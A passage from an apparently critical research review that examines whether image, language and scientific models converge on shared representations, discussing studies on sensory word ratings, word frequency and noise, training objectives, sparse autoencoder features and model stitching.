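GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini improved most over the text-only models on dimensions that correlate with vision in human ratings. A dimension's correlation with vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. They conclude that visual input probably helps, and that the benefit extends to related dimensions such as touch.

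Access to images may plausibly have helped GPT-4, but its gains over GPT-3.5 are weak evidence of this. The two models differ in much more than access to images, and GPT-3.5's unusually low scores on vision and imageability left the most room to improve there. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, does about as well as GPT-4. They take this as support for their general conclusion, but it counts against the idea that GPT-4 needed images. In the similarity judgements across six modalities, GPT-4's advantage over the other models wasn't particularly large for colours either.

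A later result fits the visual explanation even less well. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. The correlation between its vision ratings and people's was −0.08, and its overall agreement with the human structure was only 0.19 by representational similarity analysis (RSA).

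Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on human ratings of 2,358 English concepts, and agreement rose to 0.72 on a separate set. Training on Dutch ratings instead brought agreement to 0.58 on the English set. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. Further training on questions and answers helped much less.

A few thousand ratings contain no pictures or sounds, so some of the original gap must have come from how the model turned what it had learned into numbers on a human scale. But the ratings do contain information about human perception, so it's hard to tell how much the model already had and how much it learned from the ratings.

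Newer models generally match people's word ratings more closely. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* compares four language models with people on 385 words and finds moderately strong agreement on the sensory and motor dimensions. This agreement is weaker than for other kinds of word rating, but stronger in the more recent models. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 751 nouns and 14 dimensions. The best model's correlation with people's ratings was about 0.76, averaged over dimensions that include colour, sound and touch but also morality and time. They estimate that people's ratings agree with each other at about 0.89, roughly 0.1 higher.

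The same models did far worse when they had to list properties of abstract words, such as "justice", without being told which dimensions mattered. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, inner states, social content and word associations. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, and larger models did no better. The models' answers resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's. Many of these models have learned from images, so we can't conclude much from this about text-only training.

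These ratings all test whether a model has learned facts about perception. A model can correctly rate flowers as something people experience strongly through smell without representing what any flower smells like, or even which flowers smell alike.

### Edits to a photograph

To test whether what vision and language models share includes visual detail, He and colleagues altered 1,000 COCO photographs and used their linear-map measure to compare the models again. They turned the photographs grey, rotated them by 15 degrees, removed the background or removed the objects, and left the captions unchanged.

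The paper reports the effects mainly as t-values, which divide the average change by its uncertainty. Positive values below mean that agreement fell. With eight pairs of models, a value beyond about 2.4 in either direction is unlikely to be chance, though this threshold doesn't correct for multiple tests. The first number in each cell is for predicting the vision model from the language model, and the second is for the reverse.

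| Edit to the photograph | BLOOM and OpenLLaMA | Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | −0.8 / −1.3 | 8.1 / 2.7 |
| Rotation | −1.8 / −3.1 | −1.1 / −0.6 |
| Background removed | 3.4 / 7.3 | 21.4 / 5.6 |
| Objects removed | 10.1 / 11.7 | 12.8 / 12.2 |

Removing content from the picture always lowered agreement, while rotating it never did. He and colleagues conclude that the models share meaning, not appearance. However, with the second group of language models, converting the picture to greyscale lowered agreement by a small but consistent amount. He and colleagues suggest that these models are more sensitive to colour words in the captions. If so, a visual property can affect agreement when the text mentions it.

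The vision model's training could also explain why greyscale and rotation matter so little. DINOv2 is trained to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same image, which encourages it to ignore changes in appearance. The experiment therefore can't show whether language lacks a detail or the vision model has discarded it.

Edits to the captions suggest that much of the agreement depends on which things are present. With BLOOM and OpenLLaMA, keeping only the nouns or scrambling the word order didn't make the language vectors worse at predicting the vision vectors. Both edits did make the vision vectors worse at predicting the language vectors, especially scrambling (t = 22.8). With the other language models, every caption edit lowered agreement in both directions.

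He and colleagues call one of their edits "role shuffling", but they put the words in random order instead of swapping who does what, which would turn a caption about a dog chasing a cat into one about a cat chasing a dog. The scrambled captions show that something about word order matters, but not whether the shared structure distinguishes those two scenes.

One result from He and colleagues suggests finer agreement. They used 1,000 text prompts, each with two generated images and a record of which one a person preferred. In every pair of models, the preferred images agreed more with the prompts. But the test doesn't show why people preferred those images. The other image might have lacked an object mentioned in the prompt, a difference in content of the kind that the other edits had already shown to matter.

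### Telling a model to see

Text-only models may have more perceptual structure than these tests detect. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave Qwen3 models a caption and told them to imagine seeing or hearing what it described. The model then wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its internal vectors across those tokens and all layers. Using mutual kNN with ten neighbours, they compared these averages with representations from DINOv2, an image model, and BEATs, a model trained on recorded sounds.

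Writing a continuation raised agreement even without a cue. A cue to see raised the largest model's agreement with DINOv2 further and lowered its agreement with BEATs, while a cue to hear did the opposite. Larger models responded more strongly. But when Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors for the prompt and caption without letting the model write anything, adding the cue lowered agreement.

The gain therefore depends on what the model writes. Given a caption about *nasi goreng Pattaya* (fried rice in an omelette) and no cue, Qwen3 wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard and a cultural centre. When told to see the dish, it described rice, egg, shrimp and vegetables, and the caption's nearest neighbours became other dishes.

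Wang and colleagues found that visual vocabulary alone didn't explain the higher agreement. Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered agreement, and so did removing the sensory words from the continuations, which suggests that the descriptions have to suit the subject. The instruction doesn't have to be "imagine", however, since "describe" could raise agreement more.

This is good evidence that a text-only model has learned a lot about how kinds of things typically look and sound, and that a single pass over a short caption shows only part of it. In effect, the model expands the caption with details learned in training, but those details can be wrong. When told to see a "MOLA map of Suess", a map of a crater on Mars, Qwen3 generated speculation about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and agreement fell.

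The visual cue also helped Qwen3-14B slightly when it answered questions about pictures using only captions written by another model. Telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its overall score from 64.78 to 67.14, but didn't improve its performance on calculation or translation questions.

None of this gives the model access to an individual scene. Suppose two photographs of *nasi goreng Pattaya* have the same caption, which doesn't mention the plate, but one plate is blue and the other is white. The language model receives identical input for both, so it can only guess the plate's colour. A vision model can use the colour to tell the photographs apart.

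## Do models agree less about rare concepts and unfamiliar inputs?

Qwen3 described *nasi goreng Pattaya* accurately, but its text about the "MOLA map of Suess" was useless, presumably because people have written far more about fried rice than about that map. A model's representation of a concept is an estimate based on a limited number of examples. When there are few examples, the estimate depends heavily on which ones were in the training data, so a model trained on other examples will make different errors.

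A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that two models represent a word as the same ideal vector of length 1, each with its own random error of length $s$. In a space with many dimensions, independent errors are almost at right angles to each other and to the ideal vector. Once the two spaces are rotated to match, the cosine between the two representations is about

$$\frac{1}{1+s^2}.$$

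The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If the same holds here, a word 100 times rarer has 10 times the error. An error of 0.1 for the common word gives a cosine of 0.99, while an error of 1 for the rare word gives 0.5.

### Shared attributes, different weights

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, include this kind of noise in a general model of why representations agree. In simplified notation, a network's representation of an item $X$ is

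$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X) \odot M(X)\big) + \eta(X).$$

- $Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which attributes the item has. The Golden Gate Bridge is a tourist attraction and a piece of transport infrastructure, but lacks most other attributes. This list is the same for every network.
- $M(X)$ contains the weight of each attribute, which depends on the network's design, data and training objective. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry.
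- $A$ is the network's dictionary, which assigns each attribute a direction in the vector space.
- $\eta(X)$ is the error left by limited training.

The similarity between two items then has three parts:

$$\langle f(X_1), f(X_2)\rangle = \underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{shared}} M_i(X_1)\,M_i(X_2)}_{\text{signal}} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

The signal comes only from attributes that both items have. The bias arises because the dictionary's directions aren't exactly at right angles, so different attributes also contribute a little. The noise comes from the errors $\eta$.

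Two items that share many attributes have a strong signal in every network, so they are close in all of them. The similarity between items that share no attributes consists entirely of bias and noise, which vary between networks. The model therefore predicts that networks will agree on which items are neighbours but not on the global layout, as in the Aristotelian hypothesis.

Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this using thresholds. Suppose every item has 20 equally weighted attributes, and bias and noise together change a similarity by at most 0.1. Two items that share eight attributes have a signal of 8/20, or 0.4, so their similarity is at least 0.3 in every network. Any pair with a similarity of at least 0.3 must share at least four attributes. Pairs that share four to seven attributes can reach 0.3 in one network and fall below it in another.

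Real weights are much less equal. In the dictionaries that Bangachev and colleagues extracted from COCO data, a network's 95th-percentile weight was roughly 5 to 23 times its 5th-percentile weight. If the ratio is 10, one heavily weighted shared attribute can contribute as much to the signal as 100 lightly weighted ones, because its weights in the two items are multiplied. The number of shared attributes is then a poor guide to which of two neighbours is closer. This fits the near-total disagreement between models about nearest neighbours in very large galleries.

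The proof also requires the worst-case bias and noise to total at most 1. With 128 attributes per item, the average overlap between dictionary directions was roughly 0.02 to 0.04, which puts the worst-case bias alone above 2. The actual bias should be much smaller, because positive and negative overlaps probably largely cancel. Still, the proof is better evidence that the explanation is plausible than that it holds for real networks. It also leaves the RSA results partly unexplained, since models partly agree on the order of distances between largely unrelated items.

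Bangachev and colleagues tested the bias part by subtracting each network's average vector from its representations and rescaling the results. On COCO, this raised agreement on ten nearest neighbours for every pair of models. Sparse features, which they used to approximate the shared attributes, often agreed better across modalities than the original vectors did.

### The word-frequency experiment

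Bangachev and colleagues tested the noise part on single English words, because they could measure how frequent each word is. They compared six language models (two each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families) with six text-embedding models (two each from BGE, Nomic and F2LLM). The largest model had about 4 billion parameters.

They ranked common words by frequency using the wordfreq library and split the list into overlapping windows of 500 words, each starting 250 words after the previous one. Within each window, they computed mutual kNN with ten neighbours for all 36 pairs of models. They always used the language model's middle layer instead of searching for the best one. Chance agreement is 10/499, or about 0.02.

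Agreement was consistently higher for more common words, with scores ranging from about 0.10 to 0.35 across pairs and windows. Bangachev and colleagues fitted a straight line to agreement against $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the average word frequency in a window, and reported a consistently good fit.

The effect is moderate. The horizontal axis of their chart runs from about 25 to 150, and the slopes are no steeper than about 0.00075 per unit, so the fitted agreement falls by at most about 0.09, or slightly less than one neighbour in ten, from the most common words to the rarest.

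Those axis values correspond to frequencies from about one word in 600 to one in 22,500, so even the rarest words tested are fairly ordinary. Frequency falls by a factor of 36 over this range, so the predicted noise rises only sixfold, and the tenfold increase for a word 100 times rarer is an extrapolation beyond the data.

The good fit supports the noise explanation but doesn't establish the square-root law. Other smooth curves could look nearly straight over such a short range, and neighbour overlap doesn't have to fall in proportion to noise. In the calculation at the start of this section, for example, small errors lower the cosine in proportion to the square of the noise.

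The trend persisted when Bangachev and colleagues used only words that are a single token in every model, or only one part of speech, such as nouns. It also appeared with seven of the eight similarity measures they tried. It was weaker between two language models or two embedding models, but still strong when measured by ten-neighbour overlap.

These controls don't remove every alternative explanation. A window of very common words may contain natural groups, such as numbers or family members, that make the ten nearest neighbours easy to identify. Less common words may have few closely related words in their window, which would make the choice of neighbours more arbitrary even if every model represents the words well. A larger, fixed gallery would help separate the effect of a word's own frequency from the effect of the other words it is compared with.

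Every model in this experiment processes text, so the result isn't direct evidence about agreement between images and text. A separate analysis is more relevant because it compared 30 sets of representations, some from image models. Across all 435 pairs, agreement tended to be higher when the model with less training data had seen more text or images. We'd expect this if the less-trained model contributed most of the noise, but the finding concerns the total amount of data, not the rarity of particular concepts.

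Earlier work on word embeddings found that a word's frequency explains only part of the variation in its stability across models. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) retrained the same model from different random starting points and measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours the resulting models shared. Rare words were generally less stable than common ones, but the stability of medium-frequency words varied enormously. For "international", three retrained models shared only four of ten neighbours on average.

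In a broader analysis of 2,521 words, Wendlandt and colleagues found that the strongest predictors of embedding stability included a word's part of speech and how early it first appeared in the training text. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) points out that most such factors are related to frequency. The effect of frequency is therefore hard to isolate or rule out.

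### Rare concepts in images and text

The most relevant comparison between images and text, *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023), suggests the opposite. It represented each concept by averaging a vision model's vectors for many photographs of it, and a language model's vectors for its name across Wikipedia sentences. It then used some of the concepts to find the rotation that best matched the two spaces, and tested that rotation on the rest.

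A match counted as a success if the correct name was among the 100 names, out of 79,059, nearest to the rotated image vector. Random guessing would succeed about 0.15% of the time. The table shows the success rates for the vision model ResNet152 and the language model OPT-30B.

| Property of the concept | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the name | 64.0% | 56.1% | 24.7% |
| Number of meanings | 57.2% | 39.6% | 25.4% |
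| Variation in how the name is used | 67.6% | 65.1% | 43.7% |
| Variation among the photographs | 70.5% | 63.4% | 58.4% |

Names outside the 100,000 most frequent words and phrases did much better than names in the top 10,000, probably because common words tend to have more meanings. Averaging the representations of a word such as "crane" over many sentences mixes the bird with the machine, while the photographs show only one of them. Li and colleagues analysed frequency and number of meanings separately, so we can't tell from their results what effect rarity has among words with the same number of meanings.

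The rare names may also be more familiar to the models than their rank suggests. Many consist of several words, and for models such as OPT, Li and colleagues used the vector of the name's last token. "Royal palm" is a rare phrase, but "palm" is a common word, so the model can build its representation of the phrase from what it has learned about palms. Landing among 100 names is also a fairly lenient test, since representing the phrase as another kind of palm would put the vector in the right area.

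Frequency in Wikipedia also doesn't show how much the vision model has learned about a concept. The noise model adds the vision model's errors to the language model's. If the vision model has seen 10,000 examples of something and the language model only 100, almost all the noise comes from the language model. A proper test would therefore have to measure how rare a concept is in both images and text.

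Counting how often captions mention a concept isn't enough to test whether models agree less about rare concepts. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) counts mentions of various concepts in LAION-400M captions, but cautions that these counts don't measure how often people describe a concept when it is visible. For example, few people use the word "yellow" when captioning a photograph of a banana. Rare and common concepts may also differ in how concrete they are, and He and colleagues leave open whether representations of concrete concepts agree better across modalities than those of abstract ones.

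*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares natural photographs with the output of four image generators and finds larger discrepancies for concepts that are rare in the photographs. This suggests that the generators learned those concepts poorly. The finding doesn't show that the generators disagree with each other, because two of them could fail in the same way. Whether rarity lowers agreement between images and text is still an open question.

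### Molecules for models trained on materials

An input can also be unlike anything in the training data. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. The models' inputs include text codes for molecules, protein sequences and the three-dimensional positions of atoms.

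For models that take atomic positions as input, Edamadaka and colleagues treated OMat24, a large collection of materials, as familiar data because most of these models had trained on it. They treated OMol25, a collection of molecules, as unfamiliar data. In one model they examined closely, the molecules lay well outside the cluster of materials, and the model made larger errors when predicting their energy.

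On the familiar materials, models that predicted energy more accurately were more similar to the best model. Weak models differed from the strong ones and from one another. Training data mattered more than design here. Two models of different design trained on OMat24 agreed more than two models of the same design trained on different data.

On the unfamiliar molecules, almost all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained nearly identical information. The representations now grouped by model design instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that they had collapsed to a form that lacks features needed to describe large, complex molecules.

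Agreement on unfamiliar data rose or fell depending on the measure. The models agreed less about local neighbourhoods for the molecules than for the materials, but more about the overall layout. This would happen if, for example, every model could still separate large molecules from small ones but had little reliable information about which large molecules resembled each other.

### Agreement through shared ignorance

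The noise calculation predicts that agreement falls as errors grow, but only if the errors are independent. If the errors of the two models have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, the cosine between the representations becomes

$$\frac{1+\rho s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

If each model's error is ten times as long as the ideal vector, independent errors give a cosine of about 0.01. If the errors are correlated with $\rho = 0.8$, the cosine rises to 0.80, even though the ideal vector still accounts for only about 1% of each representation's squared length. Two models can therefore agree closely while both are almost entirely wrong. When Bangachev and colleagues compared models of the same type, they left out pairs from the same family because of a related concern that similar training data would give them correlated noise.

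At least one known tendency of neural networks could produce such shared errors. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on increasingly unfamiliar inputs across eight datasets. The models' predictions tended to move towards a constant, close to the best single prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction is roughly the frequency of each class in the training data.

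Kang and colleagues traced this to how signals pass through the layers. Training tunes a layer's weights to the directions in which familiar inputs vary. Unfamiliar inputs fit those directions less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed internal constants dominate the output. Two classifiers trained on the same labels would then drift towards the same answer.

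This explains agreement between predictions more directly than agreement between representations. A constant vector doesn't make some items more similar than others, so two similarity tables can match only through whatever variation remains. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that networks predicting unbounded quantities without normalisation layers can diverge on distant inputs. Scientific models that predict energies may therefore not all behave like classifiers.

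An informal test found the same pattern of agreement between image classifiers on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to fall outside the standard ImageNet classes, as in the original comparison. The pattern disappeared on randomly generated images. The ImageNet-O result suggests that classifiers can agree on images from outside their training classes, but it is weak evidence that they understand unfamiliar things in the same way. The photographs still contain ordinary textures, shapes and backgrounds, and classifiers trained on the same data may mistake a new object for the same familiar one.

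Checking whether models that agree more also predict better can help distinguish shared knowledge from shared ignorance. Edamadaka and colleagues did this with QM9, a collection of small molecules that was also unfamiliar to many of their models. Models that predicted energies more accurately agreed more with the best performer, Orb V3, on a global measure, so shared ignorance can't easily explain the whole trend.

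One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies well but agreed only weakly with Orb V3 and the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that MACE-OFF has found a narrower solution, and Orb V3 does perform much better on a more varied set of molecules. However, MACE-OFF was trained on molecules and Orb V3 on materials, so the disagreement could also reflect something about molecules that the materials models have not learned.

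## How far does the training objective separate models that see the same kind of data?

Different training data may explain why MACE-OFF and Orb V3 disagree, but models trained on the same photographs can also represent them differently if their training objectives differ. Vision models are useful for studying this effect because researchers train them with several different objectives, whereas most language models learn by predicting text.

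### One photograph, four objectives

Take a photograph of a brown dog leaping for a red frisbee on a beach.

A classifier trained to name a dog's breed gets the same reward whether the dog is leaping or asleep, so its objective does not reward representing the pose, the frisbee or the weather. The beach is a partial exception, because sand helps predict the label if the training photographs show retrievers by the sea more often than other breeds. The classifier may then come to rely on it.

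Self-supervised models learn from unlabelled images. One common method trains the model to give similar vectors to two crops of the same photograph and dissimilar vectors to different photographs. If one crop contains the dog's head and the frisbee, and the other contains its tail and some sand, recording the frisbee would make their vectors less similar. This objective therefore penalises that information, whereas the classifier's objective neither rewards nor penalises it. The brown coat and the light appear in both crops, so they help the model match them.

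Another self-supervised method, the masked autoencoder, hides patches of an image and trains the model to fill in the missing pixels. To fill in a patch of beach, the model needs the grain and brightness of the sand, so texture is useful to represent even though a caption would rarely mention it.

CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. If a picture's caption is "dog catches frisbee at the beach", the frisbee and the action help CLIP match the two, but the grain of the sand doesn't. Huh and colleagues describe CLIP as optimised to capture only what images and text share, but note that it still does very well on many purely visual tasks.

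A training objective is only a rough guide to the information a trained network contains. A classifier may still carry information about a dog's pose because nothing has removed it. But a difference in how strongly two networks emphasise the same information can be enough to change which photographs are neighbours in their representations, as in the attribute model of Bangachev and colleagues.

### Changing CLIP's objective

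The closest thing to a direct test is to change a trained model's objective. In the original experiment, Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models' agreement with language models dropped after further training on ImageNet's object labels. The models before and after share an architecture and their early training, so neither of those can explain the drop. But the further training also added new photographs, so the new objective may not be the only cause.

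The drop is compatible with the convergence hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues limit their argument to models that must do many tasks and accept that specialised models might find shortcuts. Naming objects is a narrower task than matching captions. Still, these models presumably got better at recognising ImageNet objects while their representations became less similar to those of language models, so improvement on a visual task doesn't always bring vision and language closer.

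### Why do strong vision models cluster?

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that varied in architecture, training data and objective. The strongest models still had very similar representations, while the weak models' representations differed from one another.

They also mapped the models, using the negative logarithm of agreement as the distance between each pair. This somewhat exaggerates how scattered the weak models are, because a fall in agreement from 0.10 to 0.05 adds as much distance as a fall from 0.50 to 0.25. The comparison also included networks with random weights, which have no learned content to share.

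The cluster is real, but strong models have more in common than representing the same world. Many learn from large, overlapping collections of web images, and their developers borrow successful designs from each other. Huh and colleagues raise a version of this concern themselves, noting that researchers often aim for systems that resemble human reasoning and that designs suited to the available hardware tend to succeed. Either tendency could make models more similar even if other good representations exist.

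Comparing existing models can't separate these explanations well, because their objectives, data and designs tend to vary together. Researchers would need to train strong models with the same objective on data collections that share no sources, and train others with different objectives on a single collection.

### Does similarity on one dataset carry over to another?

The survey measured similarity on one set of photographs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with similar representations on one dataset also have similar representations on others. It compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including ImageNet, flowers, aircraft and medical images. The models fell into three groups by training objective: supervised classifiers, self-supervised models and image-text models such as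 CLIP.

They computed CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, which gave 2,016 scores per dataset, and then correlated the scores between datasets. Suppose three pairs of models score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on ImageNet, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on flowers. The correlation is 1, although every pair is less similar on flowers. The method therefore tests whether the *ranking* of pairs carries over between datasets, and does not measure how similar the models are.

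The correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that similarities "rarely transfer", which is true of the scores but seems too strong a claim about their ranking.

Training objective made a clear difference. Self-supervised models had the most consistent rankings, even when compared with models from another group. Rankings were least consistent between classifiers and image-text models. Architecture mattered little, and model size mattered somewhat. Image-text models were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture or training data.

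Ciernik and colleagues suggest that classifiers and image-text models learn features that fit particular categories too closely to work the same way on other images. Two classifiers trained on dog breeds might represent dogs similarly but arrange aircraft in unrelated ways. Self-supervised models have no fixed list of categories, so how similar their representations are to those of other models may depend less on what the images show.

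Other explanations are possible, and Ciernik and colleagues raise some of them. In their sample, only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k (a larger version of ImageNet) was a classifier, so it is hard to separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. They also took the self-supervised models' vectors from a layer that may be further from the model's final task.

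Some of the apparent consistency of self-supervised training may also come from the variety of its methods, which include both matching crops and filling in pixels. This variety can spread out the scores, and a correlation depends on how much the scores vary. If every pair in a group scores between 0.85 and 0.90, small changes can reshuffle the whole ranking, whereas it would take much larger changes to do so if the scores ran from 0.2 to 0.9.

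Ciernik and colleagues also found that whether accurate models are alike depends on the dataset. They compared each pair's similarity with the gap in accuracy between the two models. On datasets confined to one subject, such as flowers, the relationship was strong, and they found no pairs of accurate but dissimilar models. On ImageNet it was weak, and many pairs were accurate despite low similarity.

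Their explanation is that ImageNet photographs contain many clues, including the background, so several strategies can succeed, while fewer work for telling similar flowers apart. This fits Huh and colleagues' argument that a harder problem has fewer solutions. But it also means that models can perform well on a broad set of photographs without converging on one representation, at least as measured by CKA. Huh and colleagues measured shared neighbours on photographs of places, so the two results don't directly conflict.

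### Do the models share individual features?

All of these scores compare whole vectors. Two models might build their vectors from the same components in different proportions, and a sparse autoencoder can help test this. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each of a model's vectors by adding a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many respond to something people can name, such as percentage signs in a text.

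Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of their 30 sets of representations. They allowed 32 active features per item for text models, 64 for image-text models and 128 for image models. They then computed mutual kNN on samples of 1,000 COCO items, using the feature activations instead of the original vectors.

Sparse features usually raised agreement when it was measured over ten neighbours. Most exceptions were pairs of models of the same modality, many of which already agreed closely. Over 100 neighbours, a tenth of the sample, sparse features lowered agreement, so the gain was limited to fairly close neighbours.

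The original vectors of masked autoencoders agreed unusually little with those of other models, both in these experiments and in Huh and colleagues' experiments. Comparing sparse features instead largely removed this gap. A plausible interpretation is that a masked autoencoder learns much of the same content as other vision models, but that texture and other details needed for its training objective, filling in missing pixels, dominate the distances between its vectors.

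Part of the gain may come from simpler processing steps, though. Before it looks for features, a sparse autoencoder subtracts an offset that starts out as the average vector. Subtracting the average raises agreement by itself, and the comparison used raw vectors. Bangachev and colleagues also discarded features that were active on more than 10% of items. Comparing sparse features with centred vectors would show how much the features themselves contribute.

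Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that even a single model doesn't yield a stable list of features. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights.

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them one to one to maximise total similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder, which detects features, and the decoder, which rebuilds the vector. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

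Only 42% of the features were shared, and the figure was 30% for a larger dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Adding more runs increased the number of matched features only slowly. Across nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an older design shared more features, so the low figures don't apply to every sparse autoencoder.

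Training autoencoders on more data also makes more of their features match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one autoencoder design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens already rebuilt the model's vectors nearly as well as the reference.

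The results on sparse features and random seeds are compatible because mutual kNN doesn't require features to match one to one. Suppose one dictionary has a feature for dogs and another for beaches, while a second has one feature for dogs on beaches and one for dogs elsewhere. No feature in the first dictionary has an exact counterpart in the second, but in both, the nearest neighbours of the leaping dog are other dogs on beaches. Ghosh and colleagues cite supporting work by Gerasimov and others, which found that features that change with the random seed tend to fall within small groups of directions that recur across seeds.

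Sparse features can therefore reveal shared neighbourhoods without identifying the universal list of attributes that Bangachev and colleagues assume. The seed results don't rule out such a list, but they make it hard to claim that any one autoencoder has found it. And if two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 42% of their features, a similar figure for two different models is no evidence that the models differ.

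Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tested the distinction more directly by training pairs of sparse autoencoders either to convert one model's vectors into another's or to give matching features for the same input. Pairs that did well at one task didn't reliably do well at the other. In theory, the two goals are equivalent if the autoencoders rebuild vectors perfectly and every combination of features gives a different vector. The second condition isn't guaranteed when an autoencoder has more features than the vector has dimensions.

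### Stitching two networks together

Researchers also compare networks by what they can do. Model stitching joins the first layers of one network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver. A simple layer between them learns to convert the sender's vectors into a form that the receiver can use. The combined network is

$$B_{>l} \circ s \circ A_{\le l},$$

where $A_{\le l}$ is the sender up to layer $l$, $B_{>l}$ is the rest of the receiver and $s$ is the stitch. Only the stitch learns. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver alone, the two networks count as compatible at that layer.

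Huh and colleagues cite stitching results as evidence of convergence. Lenc and Vedaldi successfully stitched a network trained on ImageNet's objects to one trained on photographs of places. Bansal and others successfully stitched self-supervised models to classifiers. If successful stitching required shared information, these results would suggest that neither the data nor the objective matters much.

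*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that two networks can be stitched together successfully even when they rely on different information. One network was trained on images of handwritten digits with randomly coloured backgrounds, so that only shape predicted the answer. Another was trained on images with random digits, so that only colour predicted the answer. Smith and colleagues then stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which each digit had its own background colour. The combination was more accurate than the shape network alone at all five layers they tested.

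Because the colour network could have passed on some information about shape, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and used only such patches to train and test the stitch. The receiver had learned greyscale digits. The combined network was 100% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own task. The stitch still succeeded when they replaced the sender with ten clusters of random vectors, one per class.

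This works because the stitch is trained on labelled examples. The receiver already turns ten groups of vectors into ten answers, and the sender supplies ten well-separated groups. Whatever the groups represent, the stitch only has to move the red group to the region that the receiver classifies as zero.

In the patch and noise experiments, the stitch learned a different task from the receiver's, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge is unusual. Ten clean groups are also easy to match up, although Smith and colleagues report successful stitches on harder data, including between networks trained on ImageNet and networks trained on birdsong. Their experiments show that stitching can succeed without shared information, but the networks in the earlier studies may still have used the same information.

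*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) says the failure arises because standard stitching doesn't test which changes to an input each network ignores. The colour network ignores shape and the shape network ignores colour, but a score based only on final answers can miss this. The paper argues that comparing outputs is too lenient and comparing vectors directly at the stitch can be too strict. Its alternative is to train the stitched network to reproduce the receiver's normal activity in the layers after the stitch.

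It may be safer to infer that networks will stitch well from their similar tables than to infer similar tables from good stitching. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), show that agreement between similarity tables can bound the error after stitching. Networks with different tables could still stitch well under such a bound. Structural scores such as CKA also can't fully replace behavioural tests. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), they can miss changes that strongly affect a model's predictions and react to changes that don't.

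### Same picture, different internals

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it at every position produces the whole picture. Plotting one internal neuron's value at every position produces another picture, which shows what that neuron contributes.

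One of Kumar and colleagues' networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved through an open-ended search instead of training towards a fixed target. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, to train another network to draw the same skull.

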